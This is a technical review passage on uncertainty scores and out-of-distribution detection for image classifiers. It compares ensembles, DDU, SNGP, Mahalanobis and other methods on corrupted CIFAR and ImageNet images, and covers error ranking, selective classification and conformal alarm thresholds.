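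### Better scores from the same ensemble

The benchmark includes another way to score the same ten networks, called the credal wrapper. For each class, it notes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. It then considers every set of class probabilities within those ranges, and its score is the highest entropy among them minus the lowest. This raised the AUROC on all four tests:

| Score from the same ten networks | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
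|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

The credal score reacts much more strongly than mutual information to a single dissenting member. Suppose there are two classes, four members give class A a probability of 0.99, and a fifth gives it 0.5. Probabilities between 0.5 and 0.99 have entropies from 0.056 to 0.693, so the credal score is 0.637, while the mutual information is only 0.159. If two members give 0.99, two give 0.01 and one gives 0.5, the mutual information rises to 0.510 but the credal score is still 0.637. This sensitivity may help when all but one of the members make the same mistake on an unfamiliar image.

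With the credal score, the ensemble beats DDU on both CIFAR-10 tests, by 0.019 and 0.017, so whether DDU matches an ensemble depends partly on how the user scores the ensemble. A poorly chosen score can also make detection much worse. Hofman and colleagues tried a measure of disagreement based on the predicted labels, which is zero whenever all members choose the same label. It lowered the ensemble's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images from 0.901 to 0.799, because the members usually agree on the label even for unfamiliar images.

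Ensembles that need less compute gave conflicting results. Hofman and colleagues trained ten linear output layers on the features of one network. On CIFAR-10, the layers' disagreement detected unfamiliar images no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.502 on near images and 0.498 on far ones. Steger and colleagues used the same design on the mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, and it separated ambiguous digits from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.962, better than five full networks. When the features are fixed, the loss for a linear layer has no separate minima where the ten layers could settle, so how much they disagree may depend on details such as when training stops. Steger and colleagues made the disagreement more reliable by training the layers to disagree on images with shuffled patches or on unlabelled images from another dataset. With handwritten letters as the extra images,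 the AUROC rose to 0.995, still slightly below DDU's.

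## Detecting corrupted images and gradual change

A foggy photograph of a lorry belongs to a class in the training set and still shows much of what the network learned to recognise, so its feature vector may differ only slightly from that of the clear photograph. Images of house numbers are easier to detect because they differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in almost every way.

### How a small shift limits the AUROC

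How well a score detects corruption depends on how far the corruption raises it, compared with how much it already varies between clean images. Suppose the scores of clean images follow a bell curve, and corruption raises every score by $s$ standard deviations. The difference between a random corrupted image's score and a random clean one's then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

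where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$.

| Shift in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.570 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.983 |

Clean photographs vary widely in lighting, sharpness and clutter, so a slight blur can easily raise a score by less than one standard deviation.

The direction in which corruption moves the features also affects the scores. In the worked example for DDU, the two class centres were at (0, 0) and (4, 0). If corruption moves an image from the first centre to (2, 0), halfway to the other class, the softmax entropy rises from 0.003 to 0.693, but the log density falls only from −2.5 to −3.8. If it moves the image the same distance at a right angle, to (0, 2), the log density falls to −4.5 and the entropy does not change. The better score may therefore depend on the corruption, since entropy responds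 to corruption that makes the class harder to recognise, while density responds to any corruption that makes the features unusual.

DDU's constraint on the features gives little assurance that they will change when an image is blurred or has pixel noise added. The proof that residual networks approximately preserve distances covers only the low-frequency part of an image, whereas blur mostly removes fine detail and pixel noise mostly adds it.

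### Corrupted CIFAR-10 images

Mukhoti and colleagues trained four network architectures on CIFAR-10 (Wide-ResNet-28-10, ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121) and tested how well different uncertainty scores separated the ordinary test images from the corrupted copies in CIFAR-10-C. They compared DDU's density with softmax entropy, SNGP and the predictive entropy of a five-network ensemble, averaging the AUROC over all corruption types at each severity. They report that DDU beat the other single-network methods with all four architectures.

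An average AUROC over corruption types can hide large differences between them. A score with an AUROC of 0.95 on noise and 0.55 on blur has the same average as one with 0.75 on both. Someone whose camera is more likely to lose focus than to produce noise should compare the scores on blurred images.

As in the tests on other datasets, DDU's network had spectral normalisation, but the softmax network and the ensemble members did not. Mukhoti and colleagues report no separate test of normalisation on corrupted images, so some of DDU's lead over softmax entropy may come from normalisation rather than the density. The comparison with SNGP is fairer because SNGP's network also had spectral normalisation.

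### Eighteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh reached a very different result in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods and tested 18 of them on ImageNet, leaving out DUQ because it was unstable and needed too much memory. For each method, they started from the same kind of pretrained ResNet-50, trained it for another 50 epochs, and used five random seeds.

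The detection test used equal numbers of clean validation images and ImageNet-C images at severity 2, with all the corruption types included. Corruption of this strength lowered the network's accuracy by 27%, so a user would reasonably want a warning.

DDU had the lowest AUROC, at 0.675. Under the bell-curve assumption, this corresponds to a shift of about 0.64 standard deviations. Even an ordinary softmax network scored higher than DDU.

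Some of the other methods had an advantage over DDU. An ensemble gives several sets of class probabilities for each image, and Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to 14 ways of turning these into one score and reported the best. For DDU, they used only the density. This may have widened the gap between DDU and the ensembles, but it hardly explains why the ordinary network also beat DDU, since that network gives only one set of probabilities and so has few possible scores.

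### A detector trained on the same corruption

The Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues ranked first. It was also the only method fitted using corrupted images, because setting the weight of each layer requires examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet-C images at severity 2 as the unfamiliar examples, and the same kind of images appeared in the test.

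The Mahalanobis method lost its lead at severity 3, where the five-network ensemble and a "shallow" ensemble (one network with several output layers) both overtook it. At severities 4 and 5 both ensembles stayed ahead, and the Mahalanobis method also fell below the ordinary network. Stronger corruption made detection easier for every method, but the Mahalanobis method improved less than the others. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that what it learned from mild corruption did not carry over well to stronger corruption.

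On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis method was again by far the best at severity 2. Its lead shrank as severity increased, possibly because its AUROC was already close to the maximum.

Training on examples can therefore help a lot if the user knows which corruption to expect and how severe it will be. Frost builds up on a lens gradually, so a frost detector would need examples of every severity.

### Why DDU led in one test and came last in the other

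The two groups used different datasets, networks, training recipes and competing methods. Neither group varied these one at a time, so any explanation for the conflict is still conjecture.

One possible reason is the number of classes, which may also explain DDU's poor results on near OOD images for ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, the features of a photograph that loses some detail may move towards a similar class instead of into an empty region, so their density stays high. Softmax entropy also beat DDU when Kotelevskii and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on paintings and drawings of familiar classes.

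The variety of the training images could have a similar effect. There are more than a million of them, and many are probably already a little dark, blurred or grainy. Mild corruption would then leave the features in a region that the training data cover well. The entropy could still rise if the corruption hid a detail the network needed to choose between classes.

A third possible explanation is that DDU's covariance matrices are singular on ImageNet. This cannot always ruin DDU, because separate matrices still did better than one shared matrix when Mukhoti and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O. But a poor covariance estimate could matter more for mild corruption. Suppose a poor estimate triples the standard deviation of clean images' scores by adding random variation. A shift of six standard deviations then becomes a shift of two, which still gives an AUROC of 0.921. But a shift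 of one standard deviation becomes a shift of one third, and the AUROC drops from 0.760 to 0.593.

The training recipe may also be responsible. Mucsányi and colleagues added DDU to a network that had already learned its features without spectral normalisation. Hofman and colleagues, who also found DDU weak on ImageNet, fine-tuned pretrained networks too, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues describe a full training run of 90 epochs. Mucsányi and colleagues also chose the learning rate and weight decay by how well each method ranked its errors on validation images, and settings that are good for that may not produce a useful density.

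Two checks that take little compute would help find the cause. The first is to compute the trained DDU network's softmax entropy on the same corrupted images. If the entropy detected the corruption well, the fault would lie in the density rather than in the network's training as a whole. Fitting one shared covariance matrix to the same features would then test whether using a separate matrix for each class caused the problem. Testing the effect of the training recipe would take more compute, because it requires training the same network on ImageNet both from scratch and from pretrained weights.

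### Rankings that change between datasets

Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their experiments on CIFAR-10 and checked whether the methods came out in the same order. They used the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It was 0.5 or less on nine of their 13 measures, which include the following:

| Measure | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
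|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.610 |
| AUROC for ranking errors | 0.515 |
| AUROC for detecting corrupted images | 0.368 |
| Accuracy | 0.220 |
| Agreement with human uncertainty about labels | 0.084 |

The best method also differed between the datasets on nine of the 13 measures. When many methods nearly tie, small random differences can reorder them, so low correlations are less surprising. That explanation works less well for detecting corrupted images, because the methods differed greatly on that task.

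Besides changing the dataset, Mucsányi and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 from scratch for CIFAR-10, with a different optimiser and schedule. The low correlations therefore cannot be attributed to the images alone, but they still suggest that a method chosen on CIFAR-10 may not be the best choice for something larger. They advise testing methods at the scale of the final application before settling on a design.

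In one comparison, DUQ fell further behind an ensemble on datasets with more classes. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, DUQ detected SVHN images about as well as the ensemble did (0.866 against 0.869). With networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was clearly behind (0.649 against 0.751). On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, DUQ labelled only 6.7% of test images correctly, and it scored 0.271 for detecting photographs of places, compared with 0.571 for the ensemble. Ni and colleagues used a different network for each of these datasets, so the number of classes may not be the only cause of the widening gap.

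### Why disagreement adds little on corrupted images

Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two parts of an ensemble's predictive entropy, average member entropy and mutual information, usually order images similarly. If these parts measured aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty respectively, they should often order images differently. For all 12 methods the researchers tested, each of which gives several predictions per image, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

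The softmax itself can produce some of this correlation, because the same disagreement about logits produces much more mutual information when the networks are unsure. Suppose two networks choose between classes A and B, and their logit differences (A minus B) are 0.5 and −0.5. They give class A probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, the average member entropy is 0.663, and the mutual information is 0.030. Now suppose the logit differences are 5.1 and 4.1. They are still 1 apart, but the probabilities are 0.994 and 0.984. The average entropy falls to 0.060 and the mutual information to 0.0012, about a twenty-fifth of its previous value.

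Another explanation is that epistemic uncertainty really is higher for ambiguous images, because ImageNet has fewer of them than clear ones for networks to learn from. To estimate how much correlation this would cause, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the networks' epistemic estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image's label, and found a rank correlation of at most 0.45. They conclude that the much higher correlations come from the way the methods split the uncertainty. However, annotator disagreement is a noisy measure of ambiguity, and noise lowers a correlation, so the unavoidable correlation may be higher than 0.45.

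Mucsányi and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained deep ensembles on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and on all of it. With the full dataset, average mutual information on test images fell from 0.161 to 0.037, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. But average member entropy also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084, although more data should not remove aleatoric uncertainty. Average member entropy evidently includes some uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data.

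This helps explain why average member entropy can detect corruption. In the ImageNet tests, it was almost always better than mutual information at telling corrupted images from clean ones. When Mucsányi and colleagues used mutual information instead of the shallow ensemble's best score, the ensemble detected corruption only about as well as the ordinary network. For MC dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off, disagreement between runs did as well as entropy under mild corruption but worse under stronger corruption. Strong corruption may make every prediction uncertain, which leaves less room for disagreement, as Xia and Bouganis argued for other unfamiliar images.

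For corrupted photographs, predictive entropy or average member entropy is therefore the better score to try first with an ensemble. Mutual information might still help if many familiar images were ambiguous, but the high correlations suggest it would not separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly.

Mucsányi and colleagues propose taking the two estimates from different methods. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score and an ordinary network's uncertainty had a rank correlation of only 0.15. DDU similarly pairs density with softmax entropy. Each score must also do its own job well, since even a random score would have a low correlation with the other. At severity 2, the Mahalanobis score performed well only after training on that corruption.

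### When the mix of images changes

Some shifts change only how common each kind of image is, whereas corruption alters every image. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) creates such shifts with photographs of celebrities. In one experiment, where the task was to recognise blond hair, people with pale skin appeared in 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images.

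No test image is of a new kind in this case, because a tenth of the training images already showed people without pale skin. This limits the AUROC for telling test images from training images. Even a score that perfectly separated people with pale skin from everyone else would rank the test image higher in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs of one test and one training image. It would give a tie in 18%, for an AUROC of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. If a group's share grew only from 50% to 60%, the best possible AUROC would be 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. A hospital whose patients gradually become older could face a shift like this, and no score for individual images would reveal it reliably.

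Averaging the scores of many images detects a small shift better than scoring a single image. If 100 images come from the same conditions and their scores vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is a tenth of that of a single score. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations in the single scores is then a shift of 2.5 standard deviations in the average, which raises the AUROC from 0.570 to 0.961. The gain would be smaller for consecutive video frames because they look alike. The average can show that conditions have changed, but not which images the classifier has labelled wrongly.

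Even a change that is easy to detect may be harmless. Slavutsky and Blei argue that distance from the training data can be misleading because some shifts hurt accuracy much more than others. In one of their simulations, an input $x$ between 0 and 1 belongs to the positive class with probability $\sigma(10x - 5)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. The best decision boundary is at 0.5. If the training inputs all lie between 0.3 and 0.7, an input of 0 is 0.3 away from the nearest one, yet the classifier can label it correctly 99.3% of the time. If the training inputs instead leave out that range, an input in the gap is at most 0.2 away from the nearest one, but the classifier may get it wrong because it had no training examples near the boundary.

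Slavutsky and Blei ran the second version and found that SNGP was more uncertain inside the gap, as it should be. DUE, a related method with learned reference points, was more uncertain at the edges, where it had training data. Slavutsky and Blei's own method, VIDS, makes the uncertainty depend on the new inputs and trains on small random samples that differ by chance from the full training set. Of the four methods they compared, only VIDS had the right pattern of uncertainty.

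Slavutsky and Blei also tested VIDS on CIFAR-10 images with defocus blur, glass blur and altered contrast. They corrupted 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images. VIDS was more accurate than SNGP and DUE on all three corruptions. They measured only accuracy in these tests, so the results do not show whether VIDS's uncertainty would flag the corrupted images.

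## Predicting which answers are wrong after a shift

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 of 100 clean photographs and 40 of 100 foggy ones. A score of 0 is assigned to every clean photograph and 1 to every foggy one, so the score detects fog perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But among the foggy photographs, all 40 mistakes tie with all 60 correct answers, so the AUROC for ranking errors is 0.5, the same as chance. The score wouldn't help a person with time to check only 50 foggy photographs choose which ones to check.

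Pooling the two sets hides this failure. Over all 200 photographs, the same score has an error-ranking AUROC of 0.75, because mistakes are more common in fog and the score is higher there. Mucsányi and colleagues saw this effect on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. The Mahalanobis score ranked errors poorly on clean images and on corrupted ones, but it did better on mixtures of the two as the corruption got stronger. An AUROC computed over clean and shifted images together therefore partly measures how well a score detects the shift.

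If the unfamiliar images all belong to new classes, every label the model predicts for them is wrong, so detecting them is nearly the same task as finding mistakes. The tasks differ more when the classes stay the same and only their appearance changes, because the model may still label some of those images correctly.

### Confidence as corruption grows

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) tested ResNets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on 16 kinds of corruption at five severities each. Accuracy fell and calibration error grew as severity rose. Under mild corruption, the methods compared had similarly low calibration errors. Under stronger corruption, ensembles of ten networks had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy.

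The ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more weights. Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its results under medium or strong corruption. Ensembles of up to 50 networks brought further gains, but five networks gave most of the benefit.

Temperature scaling was less reliable. Its calibration error was low under mild corruption but rose considerably as the corruption got stronger. A temperature chosen on clean validation images is too low if the network becomes more overconfident on corrupted ones.

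A well-calibrated classifier can still be bad at ranking its errors. If a classifier is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ranks errors no better than chance. If it instead gives its right answers 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.98, it ranks errors perfectly but has a calibration error of about 0.39. Ovadia and colleagues also measured accuracy among the answers above each confidence threshold, which is closer to measuring error ranking. Ensembles also did better than single networks on this measure, although a more accurate classifier has an advantage at any threshold.

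Artificial corruptions may not resemble the shifts that users meet. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) used datasets from WILDS, a collection of real shifts. Image classifiers had to identify animals photographed by cameras in new locations, land use in satellite images from different years, and genetic treatments in cell images from new laboratory batches. Ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than single networks by a wide margin, even when all members started from the same pretrained weights and initially differed only in their last layers.

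On two text-classification tasks, ensembles of fine-tuned transformers brought no benefit. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members started so close together that training led them all to nearly the same solution. They tested only one transformer, DistilBERT, so this result may not hold for others.

They also recorded the direction of the calibration error by subtracting confidence from accuracy. A network with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7 has a signed error of −0.2, which means it is overconfident. Ensembles were almost always less overconfident than single networks, but when the single networks were well calibrated, ensembles tended to be underconfident. Averaging partly explains this, because an ensemble's largest averaged probability cannot exceed the average of its members' largest probabilities. If one of two members gives "cat" 0.9 and the other gives "dog" 0.9,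 with no third class, the average is 0.5 for each.

### A measure that penalises confident mistakes

Postels and colleagues measured error ranking directly. Besides the AUROC, they introduced the relative area under the lift curve, or rAULC, which they compute as follows:

1. Sort the $N$ answers from most to least certain.
2. For each $k$, find $A_k$, the accuracy of the $k$ most certain answers.
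3. Divide each $A_k$ by the overall accuracy $A_N$, which is what a random selection would achieve on average. Then average these ratios and subtract 1.
4. Divide the result by the value for a perfect order, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one.

The first three steps give

$$\text{AULC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{A_k}{A_N} - 1$$

The rAULC is 1 for a perfect order, about 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. The last step makes it easier to compare classifiers with different accuracies. The table shows three orders for a classifier with three right answers and two wrong ones.

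| Answers, most certain first | AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.667 | 0.568 |
| Right, wrong, right, right, wrong | 0.667 | 0.383 |

The last two orders have the same AUROC, but the one with a mistake in second place has a lower rAULC. The rAULC therefore suits a user who will keep only the most certain answers.

### Nine scores on corrupted CIFAR images

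Postels and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over five runs. They used mutual information as the score for both their ten-member ensemble and MC dropout.

The comparison also includes three other methods that measure feature density. MIR trains the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it. DCU first trains the network to match altered copies of the same image, and PostNet learns the density together with the classifier. For each corruption, the measures cover the clean images and all five severities together. The table shows their averages over the 15 corruptions.

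| Method | Accuracy, clean CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10-C | rAULC, CIFAR-10-C | AUROC, CIFAR-100-C | rAULC, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.2% | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| MC dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble of ten | 91.0% | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | – |
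| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| MIR | 88.9% | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DCU | 94.5% | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| PostNet | 88.2% | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |

The ensemble and MC dropout ranked errors best. MC dropout needs only one trained network, but it took 5.17 milliseconds per image with ten passes, compared with 0.36 for softmax entropy and 0.49 for DDU. Among the single-pass methods, only SNGP beat softmax entropy on all four ranking measures.

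The ensemble might have done even better with a different score. When all members make similar low-confidence predictions for an image, the predicted label is likely to be wrong, but the members disagree little. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that measures of disagreement were among the worst ways to rank a deep ensemble's errors. Predictive entropy is a more natural first choice because it includes both the disagreement between members and the uncertainty in each member's prediction.

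DUQ came close to softmax entropy in AUROC but had a clearly lower rAULC, so more of its mistakes were among its most certain answers. Postels and colleagues chose the weight of DUQ's gradient penalty by validation loss, and the best value was 0, so they tested DUQ without the penalty.

DDU was last on every ranking measure, even though pooling clean and corrupted images gave it credit for any corruption it detected. Low accuracy does not explain this, because its network was as accurate as the ordinary one. Postels and colleagues argue that density does not take the predicted probabilities into account and varies with features that don't affect whether the label is right. For example, fog can give a lorry unusual features without making it look like any other class, while a cat that resembles a dog can have ordinary features and still get the wrong label.

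This argument applies to all density scores, but the other three had results much closer to those of softmax entropy. On CIFAR-10-C they had slightly higher AUROCs than softmax entropy, though slightly lower rAULCs. Something specific to this version of DDU probably made its result worse.

DDU's detection results also suggest a weak implementation. After training on CIFAR-10, it detected SVHN images with an AUROC of only 0.663 and CIFAR-100 images with 0.638, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.979 and 0.913 with a Wide-ResNet. In the same experiment, SNGP reached 0.925 on SVHN and DCU 0.992, so the general finding that single-network methods were competitive at detection did not hold for DDU on CIFAR-10. Postels and colleagues wrote their own versions of all the methods and list public code they used for DUQ and SNGP, but none for DDU. The value of 0.673 is good evidence that density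 can rank errors badly, but it may understate what a well-built DDU detector can do.

### Nightfall and rain in a driving simulator

In the driving-simulator test, Postels and colleagues trained the networks on midday scenes from four towns and tested them on gradually darker or rainier scenes. A second test used Cityscapes-C, which applies the CIFAR-10-C corruptions to real street photographs. Each pixel counted as one answer. The comparison omits DUQ because it did not converge.

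| Method | AUROC, Cityscapes-C | rAULC, Cityscapes-C | AUROC, simulator | rAULC, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| MC dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

In the simulator, softmax entropy was almost as good as the ensemble in AUROC and slightly better in rAULC. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperformed softmax entropy, but in their simulator results SNGP did very slightly worse.

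Softmax entropy does well on average but fails seriously in the dark. In one example, with the sun 5° below the horizon, the networks labelled almost the entire sky as building, and the ordinary softmax network was the most confident of those shown. Its entropy was high mainly along the edges of objects. The sun was above the horizon at 30 of the 36 light levels, so a pooled AUROC can be high even if the score fails after sunset. Anyone planning to use a classifier at night should compute the AUROC on night scenes alone.

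DDU's AUROC of 0.467 means that a wrongly labelled pixel had a higher density than a correctly labelled one slightly more than half the time. This could happen if the dark sky's features fell inside the cluster for buildings. The network would then label the sky as building, and DDU would score those pixels as familiar.

The way Postels and colleagues fitted the density may also have contributed. They assumed that features follow the same distribution everywhere in the image and that neighbouring positions are independent. They fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussians, as many as there were classes, scored each position in the network's feature map, and interpolated the scores to the size of the image. For MIR, according to their appendix, they instead reduced each feature vector from 1,024 numbers to 32 and fitted 10 Gaussians to 100,000 randomly chosen vectors.

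Two of these choices could have hurt DDU. If the fit did not use the class labels, it could have assigned several Gaussians to common classes such as road and sky while rare classes shared one. Correctly labelled pixels of rare objects would then look unfamiliar. If DDU's features were also reduced to 32 numbers, the fit would have missed any unusual variation in the discarded directions. Interpolation is a less likely cause, because the network enlarges its class scores in a similar way before computing the softmax.

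MIR's results suggest that the fit is not the whole explanation. MIR also scores pixels by density, and it did about as well as DDU on Cityscapes-C but far better in the simulator. If both used the same fit, the difference must come from the features. Refitting DDU with one labelled Gaussian per class would show how much the fit mattered, without retraining the network.

### Rejecting by density, then ranking by entropy

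DDU's defenders could object that this is the wrong test, because DDU's decision rule uses density only to identify unfamiliar inputs and uses softmax entropy to assess the rest. Postels and colleagues used density for both tasks.

Neither they nor Mucsányi and colleagues tested the two steps together. Mucsányi and colleagues came closer in their ImageNet experiments, where they ranked DDU's errors by the best score they could compute from its class probabilities, without using its density. Their results therefore test a score like the one in DDU's second step, but they are not evidence that density ranks errors well. On clean images, most of the methods they compared had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's.

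To combine the two scores, one can put every input below a density threshold at the top of the list of suspected mistakes, then sort the inputs on each side of the threshold by entropy. This gives a single ranking, so anyone who has saved both scores and the correct labels could measure its AUROC. Adding the scores would work less well because, as Mucsányi and colleagues point out, the density term is usually much larger than the entropy, so the sum would mostly follow the density.

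DDU's first step should help when the unfamiliar images belong to new classes, because every answer it rejects is wrong. It could do harm when the classes stay the same. Suppose entropy ranks the errors on foggy photographs with an AUROC of 0.80, and the density step rejects 30% of the photographs regardless of their entropy or whether the answers are right. A wrong answer and a right one are then both rejected or both accepted 58% of the time, and entropy still ranks those pairs with an AUROC of 0.80. In the other 42%, only one is rejected, and it is equally likely to be the right one or the wrong one. The combined AUROC is 0.58 × 0.80 + 0.42 × 0.50, or about 0.67. A fair test of DDU would therefore need both new classes and corrupted images of known ones.

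### Stable ranking with falling accuracy

CIFAR results may understate how well methods rank errors on larger datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues tested error ranking on ImageNet-C at each severity separately. Accuracy fell from about 78% on clean images to below 25% at severity 5, but the AUROC for ranking errors stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis score, which ranked errors badly throughout. On CIFAR-10-C, error ranking got worse as accuracy fell.

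They suggest that ImageNet's wide variety of photographs may account for the difference. CIFAR-10 scores could also fall further, since the best AUROCs on clean images were about 0.95. The networks and their training differed as well. Training the same network on increasingly varied sets of images would help separate these explanations.

The reliability of accepted answers can change even when the AUROC stays constant. Suppose the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.85. If a user sets the threshold so that half the right answers pass, about 7% of the wrong ones pass too.

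| Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 78.5% | 41% | 96% |
| 25% | 18% | 70% |

The ranking is equally good in both rows, but far more of the answers in the second row are wrong, so more wrong answers are accepted for each correct one.

### The gap to a perfect order

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare classifiers that withhold uncertain answers with an ideal one that withholds every wrong answer before any right one. If the overall accuracy is $a$ and the user accepts a share $c$ of the answers, the ideal accuracy on the accepted answers is

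$$\text{ideal}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

A classifier with 80% accuracy could ideally accept 80% of its answers without a mistake, or 90% with an accuracy of 88.9%. If its accuracy on the most confident 80% is 92%, it falls 8 percentage points short of the ideal. Part of this gap may be impossible to close, because some images are ambiguous and no score can predict which label an annotator chose.

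Calibration does little to close the gap. If an adjustment changes the confidence scores but not the order of the answers, the same answers are accepted. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. For example, logits of 2, 1 and −5 give a top probability of 0.731, and logits of 2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.752. Dividing all the logits by 2 changes these to 0.611 and 0.552, which reverses the order. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left the gap nearly unchanged.

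Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging their predictions changes which answers look most certain. That comparison used clean images, so the evidence that ensembles also rank errors better after a shift comes mainly from the CIFAR experiments of Postels and colleagues. For users who cannot train several networks, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) proposes combining the predictions of one network at several points during its training.

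The gap grew with the strength of the shift on CIFAR-10-C. This is compatible with the stable AUROC on ImageNet-C, because the gap can grow when accuracy falls even if the ranking stays equally good. In the bell-curve example, the ideal accuracy is 100% in both rows, so the gap rises from 4 to 30 percentage points.

Rabanser and Papernot also found a gap on Camelyon17, where a classifier trained to recognise cancer in tissue images from some hospitals is tested on images from another. The cause there is less clear, because Seligmann and colleagues traced much of the performance loss on this dataset to batch normalisation rather than to the new hospital's images. They largely set the dataset aside for that reason. A user should check whether a different kind of normalisation restores the accuracy before blaming the uncertainty score.

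## Setting an alarm threshold and counting the cost

AUROC measures how well a score ranks images, but a working detector also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Users normally set this threshold from the scores of familiar images, because they rarely know in advance what the unfamiliar ones will look like.

### A threshold from held-out images

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a procedure that works with any score:

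1. Set aside $n$ familiar images, the calibration images, and don't use them to train the network, fit a density or tune a setting.
2. Score them with the finished detector.
3. For each new image, count the calibration images with an uncertainty score at least as high, add 1, and divide by $n + 1$. The result is the image's p-value.
4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at most 0.05.

With 999 calibration images, a new image raises an alarm if it scores above the 50th-highest calibration score. A familiar image is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it raises an alarm if it lands in the top 50, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. This holds whether the score is an entropy, a distance or a density.

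Calibrating on the training images, as Mukhoti and colleagues do for DDU, sets the threshold too low. Suppose a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images and its 640 features follow a Gaussian distribution exactly. DDU computes the mean and covariance from those same images, so they fit the training images better than new ones. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 640 on the training images but about 734 on new images of the same class. A threshold of 695 would flag about 5% of the training images but roughly 80% of the new ones. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so these numbers are only a guide. Softmax entropy has a similar problem, because networks tend to be more confident on images they have trained on.

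### What a 5% false-alarm rate guarantees

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues note that the true rate for any one set follows a beta distribution. Its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration images, 0.7 with 999 and 0.2 with 9,999. They also offer a stricter version that holds for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration images, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector misses more unfamiliar images.

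The guarantee applies only while familiar images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. A new camera can raise the false-alarm rate even if the classifier works as well as before. Standard datasets can break this condition too. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found that the 6s in MNIST's training set lean slightly to the right, while those in its test set are more open and centred. Calibration images taken from a few videos are also less informative than the same number of independent images, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

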